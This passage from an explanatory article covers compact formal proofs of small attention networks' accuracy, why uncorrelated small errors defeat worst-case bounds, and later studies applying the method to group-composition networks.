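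The bound also depends on how well a simplification fits the network. Some of the proofs replace a large table of attention scores with a simpler one, in which each score depends only on the size of the number attended to. The closer a network's real table was to the simple one, the higher the accuracy these proofs could establish. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks.

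The networks behave as described on almost all lists. The bound is only 70.2% because the description is not detailed enough to prove a higher one with little computation. The proofs are also too long for a person to read in practice. Even for these tiny networks, working through the sub-cubic proof at one operation a second would take 24 days.

### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was error with no apparent structure. Suppose a simple description leaves out 100 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and total 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will practically never make a mistake, but a proof that must allow for the worst case can't show this.

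The problem gets worse when one step feeds into the next. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple approximation and make only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a short proof may be impossible even for a network that works well and people understand fairly well.

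One suggested alternative is to give up strict proof and argue about the typical case. For the 100 small effects, this means assuming they are unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise, and so expecting a total of about 1. This would probably be right for most networks. But it would fail if the effects were aligned on some inputs without anyone having detected it, so it offers less protection where a rare failure would be dangerous.

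Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy task and that their networks lack the MLP layers of ordinary language models. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and the proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the networks.

In a later study, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did use the method to decide between explanations. Two research teams had published apparently valid but incompatible accounts of how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not prove any useful accuracy from either account. Their own, more complete account allowed a proof that was three times as fast as running every input and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. That speedup is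 small compared with those for the largest-number networks, and the proven accuracy fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks, so even the better account was incomplete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to explaining how networks work internally, including sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits. They judged compact proofs promising because they account for many qualities of a good explanation, but Jaburi had contributed to both of the proof studies, so their judgment is not independent. They also found that researchers often neglect simplicity, and called for a clearer definition of it. Proof length is easy to count, but a person may still be unable to follow a proof with fewer operations.
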